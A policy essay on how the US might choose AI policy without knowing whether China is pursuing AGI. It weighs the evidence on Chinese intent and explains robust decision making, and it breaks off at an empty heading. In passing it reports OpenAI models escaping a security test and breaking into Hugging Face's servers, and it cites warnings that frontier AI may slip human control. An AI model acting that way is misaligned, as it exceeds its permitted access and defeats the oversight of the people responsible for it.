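# Choosing US AI Policy Without Knowing Whether China Is Pursuing AGI: Robust Decisions and Option Value

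## The decision: acting before China's aims are known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several American companies are openly trying to build it, and the US government has to decide whether to push that effort harder, let it run or slow it down. Much of the argument in Washington is about what China is trying to do. If China is making an all-out effort to build AGI first, a slow American program looks reckless, but if it mainly wants useful AI in its factories and hospitals, an American crash program would spend heavily to beat a country that isn't racing. Officials don't know which is true, and they still have to set budgets, chip rules and safety rules.

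Definitions of AGI vary. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US policy research organization, described it to a Senate subcommittee as intelligence at or above the human level across many kinds of mental work (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Others add that the system must act with some autonomy, so the question of whether China is pursuing AGI has no clear answer until the term is defined. It helps to distinguish three postures China might take: not pursuing AGI, fast-following (copying US advances once they appear), and racing to be first.

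### What Washington can do

Private companies do most of the work of building AI in the US. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) puts US private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024 and federal spending on AI research and development at $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a ratio of about 33 to 1 leaves little doubt that companies direct AI development. The federal government influences their work through policy on chips, electricity, building permits, visas for researchers, government contracts and safety rules. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces how two administrations used these powers. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan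 called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchasing.

Racing, monitoring and restraint are three different settings of those levers.

**Racing** means trying to reach AGI first, as fast as possible, and accepting higher cost and accident risk. According to Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, the government would quickly approve data centers and power plants of every type, hoard advanced chips while denying them to China, give elite researchers immediate visas, and actively hinder Chinese AGI work. It would also guard key people and sites, including the facility at Spruce Pine that produces ultra-pure quartz for semiconductors. The money might have to come from the next generation of fighter aircraft or attack submarines. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* treats the AI Action Plan as already a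 racing strategy, built on maximum acceleration and chip denial. That slightly oversimplifies the administration's position, since Transformer reports that some of its own advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near and wanted to sell American chips and software as widely as possible, which is hard to reconcile with chip denial.

**Monitoring** means developing AI at a measured pace while watching China closely and keeping the ability to speed up or slow down. The government would support adoption across industry and smaller data centers near their users. It might prepare for a giant AGI campus without building it. It would also need staff who can test frontier systems and judge developers' claims independently. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) treats this capacity as the foundation for everything else. RAND's "AGI Rideout" is a similar strategy that concentrates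 on making the US AI ecosystem resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

**Restraint** means slowing or limiting the most advanced AI development. Washington could do this alone, for instance by barring companies from training models beyond a set level of capability, or by agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit runaway progress driven by AI systems that automate AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. A deal that inspectors can check is much less risky than stopping alone, though it needs China's consent. Advocates of restraint worry that an AGI project would succeed, unlike the skeptics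 in Webster's account, who oppose public funding for AGI because they expect the project to fail.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the United States races and China was never racing, the United States would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, by Webster's estimate, on a bet that may not pay off while China consolidates its industrial strength. Racing would also raise the risk of accidents. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Today this results in flawed consumer products, but with far more capable systems it could result in a catastrophic security failure.

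The third loss, that an American race to AGI might prompt China to start its own, is harder to estimate. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant pointed to the AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and complained that it undercut people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer cites the episode as an example of how race talk breeds mistrust and hurts the prospects for international AI governance, and separately warns that such talk could become self-fulfilling. One conference remark is weak evidence about Beijing's decisions, but the mechanism is plausible enough that it has to be counted among the potential losses.

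If the United States holds back while China is racing to build AGI, the worst outcome would be China gaining what Mitre calls a wonder weapon. AGI might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back in cyberspace. A milder outcome would be a long effort to catch up. Webster expects that a country that wrongly dismissed AI would have to either accept Chinese technological dominance or spend more on catching up than it would have spent by competing from the start.

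Experts disagree about how bad losing the lead would be. Mitre also told the senators that, in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could deliver a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. If he is right, coming second would hurt the United States, but the country could survive it.

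A fast-following China fits neither error. It would not be trying to win, so there would be no race to lose in the ordinary sense. But every American advance would give China something new to copy, so faster American progress would also speed up China's to some extent.

### Intent and capability

Security analysts usually separate a rival's capabilities from its intent. They can assess capabilities by counting chips, photographing data centers and testing published models. Intent is harder to assess because it depends on a small number of leaders, who may hide it, disagree about it or change it at short notice. Physical evidence is not enough to establish intent, since the same data center can train a candidate for AGI or run a shopping app.

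Governments have a mixed record of reading intent. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet aims and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo's book on the subject, *Knowing the Adversary*, finds that leaders relied mostly on their existing beliefs, theories and personal impressions, while intelligence agencies looked more at changes in the adversary's military capabilities. A president and the agencies briefing that president could therefore draw different conclusions about China's AI aims from the same evidence, and more data on Chinese chips might change the agencies' assessment a good deal while hardly affecting the president's.

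Even certainty about China's aims would leave much of the US decision open. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which US intelligence told the players that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. The players still had to judge whether the program could work on that schedule and whether being first would confer a lasting advantage, and they disagreed. Those who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who put more weight on safety were ready to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with Beijing. A role-playing exercise cannot show what a real National Security Council would do, but this one does show that the choice depends on more than whether China is racing.

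### Why there is no agreed probability

With an agreed probability that China is racing, the choice would come down to arithmetic. Call that probability *p*. Let *W* be the loss from racing needlessly and *L* the loss from holding back when China is racing. Holding back then costs *pL* on average and racing costs (1 − *p*)*W*, so racing is the better bet when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If, to use invented numbers, a lost lead is nine times as bad as a needless race, the United States should race whenever *p* is above 10 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two officials who both put *p* at 30 percent but weighed the errors in these different ways would give opposite advice, and neither would have made a mistake in the math. The formula also assumes that racing adds no harm when China really is racing. That fits poorly with Brundage's warning, because cutting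 corners is just as dangerous in a genuine race as in a needless one.

Experts disagree about every term. On *p*, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project for the Party, while The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) concludes the opposite. In a 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines the evidence from four perspectives to assess whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Translation adds to the confusion. Transformer points out that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so a Chinese plan can endorse it without referring to what a reader in San Francisco would call AGI.

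The pace of AI affects both *W* and *L*, since a race to something decades away is mostly waste. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three camps. One considers AI overhyped, like cryptocurrency. Another expects a powerful but normal technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. The third thinks current systems may lead within years to autonomous ones that exceed human abilities and may escape human control. The camps disagree about what counts as evidence as well as what it shows. Some extrapolate from test scores, while others look at how slowly hospitals and armies adopt new tools. Each camp therefore tends to read a new result as support for what it already thought.

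Experts disagree about whether speed is harmful. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in a long, murky period before AGI in which each side guesses at the other's progress. On that view, a faster and more open race could be safer, and part of what the formula counts as a loss would be a gain.

Choosing US AI policy without knowing China's aims is a problem of deep uncertainty, which goes beyond risk in the technical sense. An insurer facing risk knows the odds from thousands of past fires. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that the parties to a decision under deep uncertainty may not know or may dispute: the model of how the system works, the probabilities of its key variables, and the value to place on different outcomes. All three apply to China. Nobody has a tested model of how Beijing responds to American acceleration,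 the probability that China is pursuing AGI is in dispute, and people disagree about how to weigh a lost lead against an AI accident. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that with frontier AI, nobody can fully list the events that would need probabilities.

A fair objection is that anyone can write down a personal probability, and anyone who acts is behaving as if they had one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, concedes that experts' subjective judgments may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, where hard data are scarce, but argues that analysts have other tools. That seems right. An official can use a private estimate of *p* to organize their own thinking, but it will not persuade a colleague who starts from a different estimate, and it is a weak basis for a policy that has to outlast them both.

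### Preparing without a forecast

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders should prepare for severe cases now rather than wait for a clearer forecast, whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology. The paper cites events that upended three presidents' plans. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce US commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that in each case officials could see many of the underlying forces but had mostly not planned for the hardest form those forces might take. They expect AI to produce similar shocks, possibly within a single presidential term, and recommend practical steps both to reduce the dangers and to strengthen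 US competitiveness.

This argument is strong on timing. Plans and tools for a crisis take longer to build than a crisis takes to arrive, a finding that recurs across the work described in RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because Chorev and Predd chose three cases in which the shock came. A fair count would also include disasters that governments paid to prepare for but that never happened.

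There is also more than one worst case. China might take a decisive lead, or an AI system built in haste might escape its makers' control, and racing to prevent the first makes the second more likely. Assuming the worst is therefore a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether the US should race, monitor or exercise restraint.

Officials can use two approaches to choose a policy without first agreeing on how likely it is that China is pursuing AGI. Robust decision making, which RAND developed, tests each policy in many simulated futures to find where it fails, and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Real-options reasoning, which comes from finance, weighs the value of being able to decide later, when officials know more, against what they would lose by waiting.

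## What the evidence says about China's pursuit of AGI

Officials can use either method without agreeing on how likely a Chinese AGI effort is, but they need evidence to list what China might plausibly be doing. As of late 2026, Beijing's published policy focuses mostly on using AI across the economy. But the heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and the Communist Party's main theory journal has published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

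### Signs that China isn't racing

Official policy is the firmest evidence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an initiative called "AI+", meaning AI added to fields such as manufacturing, scientific research or health care. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a state research institute's report on AI safety governance, describes the aim as spreading AI throughout society, so that innovation drives applications and applications drive further innovation. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology.

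Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen specialists Thompson consulted for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most. But he thinks China's political leaders don't share the American habit of fitting every breakthrough and accident into a story about AGI drawing near.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes three races that occupy Chinese developers more than AGI does. The first is for efficiency. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, redesigned how its V3.2 model processes text and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Alibaba stores its models' numbers at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need. The second race is for adoption. Chinese firms give their models away, and these have now been downloaded more times in total than American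 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The third is to build AI into physical products such as robotaxis, phones and humanoid robots. China starts this race from a strong base. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that about 2 million factory robots were at work in China in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States.

It is less clear whether China is winning these contests. AI+ is good evidence of Beijing's goals but much weaker evidence of its achievements. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares conflicting estimates of AI adoption. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 15 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26 percent in the United States.

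China's AI funding, like its policy, suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Chinese companies would struggle to raise a similar amount. At the start of the year, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi had a combined market value of $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla's alone. CSIS finds that Beijing tends to subsidize whole sectors instead of picking firms, and that about 80 percent of the competition for state support is local. This is close to the opposite of a crash program. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they had found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They also reported that most of China's influential policy advisers saw today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

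These facts are weaker evidence about intent than they look, because China's modest spending is partly involuntary. Brookings concludes that US export controls and more limited funding make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to compete on computing power. Low spending therefore doesn't show whether Chinese labs don't want more chips or can't get them. China's response to the Nvidia H200 helps distinguish the two. When the US relaxed its export controls on the chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government trying to build AGI as fast as possible would probably have accepted the chips, although one planning for a longer competition might refuse them to avoid depending on an American supplier.

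The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is also a poor test, on its own, of whether China is pursuing AGI. The US government has no such project either, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a race to AGI between American companies. Chinese companies could race in the same way.

### Signs that it is, or soon might be

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that the company was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Brookings names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as another exception to the general lack of interest. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, adds Moonshot, whose stated goals are AGI and globalization. He also points to other labs that discuss recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) on earnings calls. Chorzempa acknowledges that he is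 an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously.

More such statements came in the fall. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help.

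Founders have good reason to sound ambitious to investors, so these statements may overstate their aims. They also don't show whether the companies intend to reach AGI first. Chorzempa says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American work on the hard problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and security. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If so, they have less reason to think that whoever arrives first wins everything.

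Zhou Li's essay on the state of AI and its governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, placed fourth among 189 models ranked by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States at the frontier keeps narrowing. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower" whose labs trail American ones by months at a fraction of the cost. Copying may partly explain why the gap is so small. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since the Chinese labs also publish innovations of their own.

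Evidence of the Chinese state's interest in AGI predates the current AI boom. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI by modeling human cognition. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, later work from the same Georgetown center (CSET), refers explicitly to China's push toward AGI. Both come from researchers who read Chinese technical papers closely, but funding a line of research is much less than an all-out effort to be first.

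Some Chinese scientists think AGI will come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models. American Affairs notes that this idea, known as embodied AI, has reached high-level documents including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. An American analyst could therefore classify a humanoid robot factory as a practical application and miss that its backers consider such robots the route to AGI. Still, according to American Affairs, the most influential Chinese view in practice is probably that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

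### CNAS's four lenses

The most recent attempt to weigh this evidence is *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It offers four ways to read the same evidence about China, which Stokes calls lenses. An analyst who commits to a single lens tends to explain away whatever doesn't fit, for example by treating Liang's remarks as salesmanship or AI+ as camouflage. Trying several lenses in turn makes it harder to dismiss evidence this way.

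Stokes suggests that China's approach may be best understood as a messy and still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet," and it might never be.

This finding fits the evidence better than the claim that AGI is already a top-priority project for the Party or the claim that China isn't pursuing it at all. China's cabinet promotes factory software, city governments hand out subsidies, and a few founders hope to build AGI, so the country doesn't have a single intention. If AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda, an assessment made in 2025 probably understates the interest today.

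### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even endanger human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

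The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing also discusses deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries, and criticizes "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, an obvious reference to the United States. Near the end, Qing compares AI to a fine horse that humanity must learn to ride. The proposed remedies are safety red lines, warning systems, keeping AI under human control at all times and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing never proposes slowing down, and asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment.

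It is unclear how far this reflects policy. *Qiushi* is the Party's official theoretical journal, and its editors evidently wanted the passage read, since its website republished it on November 27 (*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026). Party media had already covered the subject in January, when *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, 2026) discussed in the *People's Daily* why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. However, jacquesthibs notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The essay also appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump for talks that touched on AI, so it may have been partly a diplomatic gesture.

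Other official statements from the same year are cooler. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. In July, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), published on Qiushi's website, discussed OpenAI models that escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Zhong accepted that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, partly blamed America's market-led approach, and insisted that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers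 warn about.

Together, these texts are decent evidence that parts of the Party take very powerful AI seriously, but they don't show much about whether China is racing to build it. A government that believes an intelligence explosion is possible has more reason to fear AI and more reason to want it first, and this belief has produced both reactions in the United States.

### Why more evidence may not settle the matter

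The evidence is hard to interpret partly because "China" covers both a state and a set of companies. A lab can aim for AGI while the ministries pay for factory automation. The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, which makes this difference harder to see. The newsletter High Capacity examined a Beijing city policy with the term in its title and found ordinary support for computing, data, models and applications, with nothing about a radical transformation of society. A researcher who counts how often the term appears in official documents would therefore overestimate the state's ambitions, and would also miss the companies' ambitions if they read nothing else.

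Secrecy is a separate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official starts with a 20 percent chance that China is racing. If an all-out program would leave visible traces 70 percent of the time, and nobody sees any, the chance falls to about 7 percent:

0.20 × 0.30 / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.07.

If the United States would detect such a program only 30 percent of the time, not seeing one lowers the chance that it exists to just about 15 percent. The absence of a visible program is therefore stronger evidence when American intelligence is better, and CSET judged that the United States and its allies still lacked the means to follow Chinese AI research closely enough to make sound decisions.

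American analysts may also be looking for the wrong kind of AGI. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that each country pictures AGI in terms of its existing strengths, which are plentiful chips and software in America and factories and robots in China. That would make it hard for either country to recognize what the other is building.

The most basic problem is that intent can be conditional. Suppose China's leaders have decided to race only if AGI looks close. A perfectly placed spy would truthfully report that China isn't racing, and the report could be out of date a month later. The policy advisers Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described held back because they doubted AGI was near, and a dramatic American result could change their minds.

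China's intent may also depend on what the US does. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees American calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. China therefore might not slow down even if the US did. But a Chinese lab that plans to copy American advances would have less to copy if American labs slowed down, and would have to take the lead itself or slow down too. Chinese leaders may not have decided what they would do in either case, so there may be no decision for US intelligence to uncover.

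### Three postures

The three postures below differ in whether anyone in China is putting serious resources into AGI and, if so, whether they are trying to get there first or to arrive soon after the Americans at lower cost. The postures describe what the state and the leading companies do between them, which outsiders can at least partly observe, rather than what anyone privately hopes.

| Posture | What China is doing | Observations that would favor it |
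|---|---|---|
| Not pursuing | Making no AGI effort; AI policy serves industry and public services | Leading labs shift their chips from training general models to running products; American breakthroughs leave Chinese budgets unchanged |
| Fast-following | Copying US advances once they appear | Chinese models match American ones after a steady lag of months; distillation continues; spending jumps after an American success |
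| Racing | Making an all-out effort to be first | The state pools scarce chips for one or two labs; spending runs far ahead of any likely revenue; top researchers stop publishing; Chinese labs reach new capabilities before American ones |

DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, so "not pursuing", read strictly, is already hard to defend as a description of China as a whole. It still fairly describes most published state policy, and it would fit the whole country if the founders' ambitions never attracted substantial funding. Fast-following best describes what the leading labs were doing in late 2026. No public evidence shows an all-out race, though a secret program or a recent decision might not have surfaced yet.

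Fast-following and racing will be the hardest postures to tell apart. Both involve the same companies, much the same chips and rapid releases of strong models, and a follower that has nearly caught up can try to overtake without building anything new. Even a sudden end to open releases would be ambiguous, since a company might stop giving its models away either to guard a breakthrough or to charge for them.

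## How robust decision making works

Robust decision making (RDM) lets officials compare policies without first settling which posture China has adopted. Analysts use simulated futures to find where a policy fails, then try to fix the policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of arguments at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged colleagues who believed in these simulations to predict how the war would go. They declined, saying the models were meant to give insight rather than predictions. The skeptics wondered what use insight was if it came from a model nobody trusted to predict. An analyst using RDM can still learn from such a model which assumptions a plan depends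 on.

### Agreeing on decisions first

Conventional policy analysis starts with a forecast. Analysts agree on the most likely future, or on probabilities for several futures, and then work out the best policy. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and accept that it works well when the forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, participants may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or choose a policy that fails because the forecast is wrong.

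In RDM, officials start with the policies and ask what they would have to believe to prefer one to another. Two officials who disagree about China might both accept that racing beats monitoring only if China is racing too and haste adds little to the risk of accidents. This wouldn't settle their disagreement, but they would know which facts it depends on, and they might find a policy that both could support for different reasons.

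Even when planners agree on assumptions, the agreement can cause problems. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the US armed services negotiate a common set of planning scenarios. Once they have approved the set, nobody wants to reopen it, partly because a new scenario might threaten some service's programs. The services then plan without considering the uncertainties that the negotiators left out.

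Popper also describes a problem that the economist Herbert Simon called "uncertainty absorption". Junior analysts know how shaky their sources are, but leaders receive a summary that leaves out most of the doubts. If analysts conclude that China is "probably fast-following", the president could easily be told that it is fast-following. In an RDM analysis, leaders can ask to see the individual futures behind a result and the assumptions that produced each one.

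### Framing the choice

Officials and analysts begin by sorting everything that matters to the decision into four groups, known as XLRM. The table applies them to the US choice on AGI as an illustration and doesn't come from a completed analysis.

| Group | What belongs in it | Illustration for US policy on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Factors outside the decision makers' control | China's posture; years until AGI is feasible; how long a first mover's advantage would last; how much haste adds to accident risk |
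| L: levers | Actions they can take and combine into policies | Funding for computing and power; chip export controls; security and testing rules; limits on training; talks with Beijing |
| R: relationships | How actions and uncertainties produce results | How spending affects the pace of research; how fast China copies US advances; how Beijing responds to US policy |
| M: measures | What counts as doing well or badly | Months of US lead or lag; chance of a serious accident; public cost; ability to change course later |

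The same item can belong in different groups for different governments. For example, China's posture is an uncertainty for Washington but a lever for Beijing. The choice of measures deserves as much debate as the facts. A working group that measured only the US lead over China would have largely decided in favor of racing before anyone ran a simulation.

RAND's work on terrorism insurance treated a political decision as uncertain instead of assuming the answer. Insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

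RAND's analysts varied that compensation from zero to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. They found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. The result depended mainly on how much Congress would compensate the uninsured and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing their own organization's work. An analysis of AI policy could treat Beijing's choices similarly, though this would be harder because Beijing may react to what Washington does.

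The weakest entries in the AI table are the relationships. No one has a validated model of competition over AGI, whereas the terrorism analysts could build on insurance records and commercial estimates of terrorism risk. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Air Force staff at a RAND workshop on planning future forces saw the availability and accuracy of models as a limit on using RDM. It recommends starting with a mostly qualitative analysis, since adequate models of emerging technologies such as AI may not exist, and suggests that such an analysis could take 8 to 12 months.

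Popper replies that a model for RDM can be a set of plain causal statements collected from experts, such as "tighter chip controls delay Chinese training runs by a year or more". Foreign policy officials already argue from models like this but keep them in their heads. Once the statements are written down, analysts can test whether experts' disagreements change which policy looks best. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) also favors using several models instead of one.

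This is a good reply to anyone who would rather trust unaided judgment, but the experts can still be wrong. If all of them wrongly believe that export controls slow China down, every model built from their statements will repeat the error, and readers may trust it more because it came from a computer. Popper and Lempert also helped develop RDM, so they have a stake in defending it. A model built from expert opinion is much more useful for finding out which disagreements matter than for estimating how well any policy would do.

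### Running many futures

In the second step, analysts run every policy through many futures, each with its own values for the uncertainties, without treating any one set of values as the best estimate. RAND calls this exploratory modeling.

Six factors with ten possible values each give a million possible futures, so analysts often use a method called Latin hypercube sampling to select a smaller set. For 200 runs, they divide the range of each factor into 200 equal slices and use every slice once, in shuffled combinations. Even a modest number of runs then covers the whole range of each factor.

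RAND used robust decision making to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water, how well the agency carried out the plan, and other factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

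It is tempting to read this as a 60 percent chance of failure, and critics can fairly object that the choice of futures brings probabilities in through the back door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI could take anywhere from 2 to 20 years and a policy fails if it arrives in less than 5. If analysts spread their futures evenly over the years, the policy fails in 3/18 of them, or about 17 percent. If they spread them evenly over the speed of progress, measured as one divided by the number of years, it fails in

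(1/2 − 1/5) / (1/2 − 1/20) ≈ 67 percent.

The range and the policy are the same in both cases, yet the share of failures is four times as high.

Popper answers that the futures are there to test the policies, and that probabilities come in only later, when officials weigh the tradeoffs. That works for the breaking point of five years, which officials can safely use because it is the same however the analysts space their futures. But officials shouldn't treat a count of failures as a forecast, and even a comparison of two policies by their counts depends partly on the futures chosen. The analysts also treat anything faster than two years as impossible by starting the range there, and no sampling method can correct that.

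### Finding where a policy fails

In the next step, called scenario discovery, analysts use a statistical program to find a short description of the futures in which the policy fails. One widely used program, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims away thin slices that contain few failures, until failures are common in the region that remains.

Two measures show how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the share of futures fitting the description that are failures. Suppose a test of racing in 1,000 futures led to 400 failures, and the program produced this description: "China isn't racing, and haste at least doubles accident risk." If 250 futures fit it and 200 of those are failures, coverage is 200/400, or 50 percent, and density is 200/250, or 80 percent.

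Dropping the condition about accidents would enlarge the region, perhaps to 500 futures, 320 of them failures. Coverage would then rise to 80 percent, but density would fall to 64 percent. The narrower description gives a more reliable warning but misses half of the failures. There is no formula for choosing between them. Analysts also prefer descriptions with few conditions, because officials need to remember the conditions and watch for them.

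The water plan had one main weakness. Costs were high only when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall at least 10 percent lower, a drop of at least 3 percent in the rain reaching underground reserves, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water. The agency's managers could therefore concentrate on that combination instead of the whole future of the climate.

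### Weighing tradeoffs and revising the policy

The managers then asked what they had to do immediately and what could wait. RAND tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments, but in which the agency would check the gap between expected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it grew too large. This change alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added some early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which cut the number to 25. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

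These results come from a model, so they don't show how well the region would have coped with a real drought. Water planners also have an advantage over AI planners because shortages usually build up slowly and agencies can measure supply. Checking every five years would be too infrequent if AI went from doing routine office work to automating its own development in a single year.

To measure tradeoffs between policies, RDM analysts often use regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. In one example, Popper plots the regret of four possible courses of action as the odds of a stressful scenario rise from 1 in 100 to 100 to 1. One option does well when the scenario is unlikely, and another when it is likely. A third is almost never the best but is second best at most points, and someone who looked at only two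 or three scenarios would probably have discarded it. RDM is designed to find options like this third one. Officials still have to decide whether its steady performance is worth giving up a better result in the future they consider most likely.

If every policy does badly in some important set of futures, the analysts and officials design a new one. For example, if a racing policy failed in futures where haste caused accidents, they might add a rule that stops a training run after certain test results. The analysts then test the revised policy in every future again, including those where the old version did well, because the new rule might cause failures of its own.

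### Testing the assumption that China is racing

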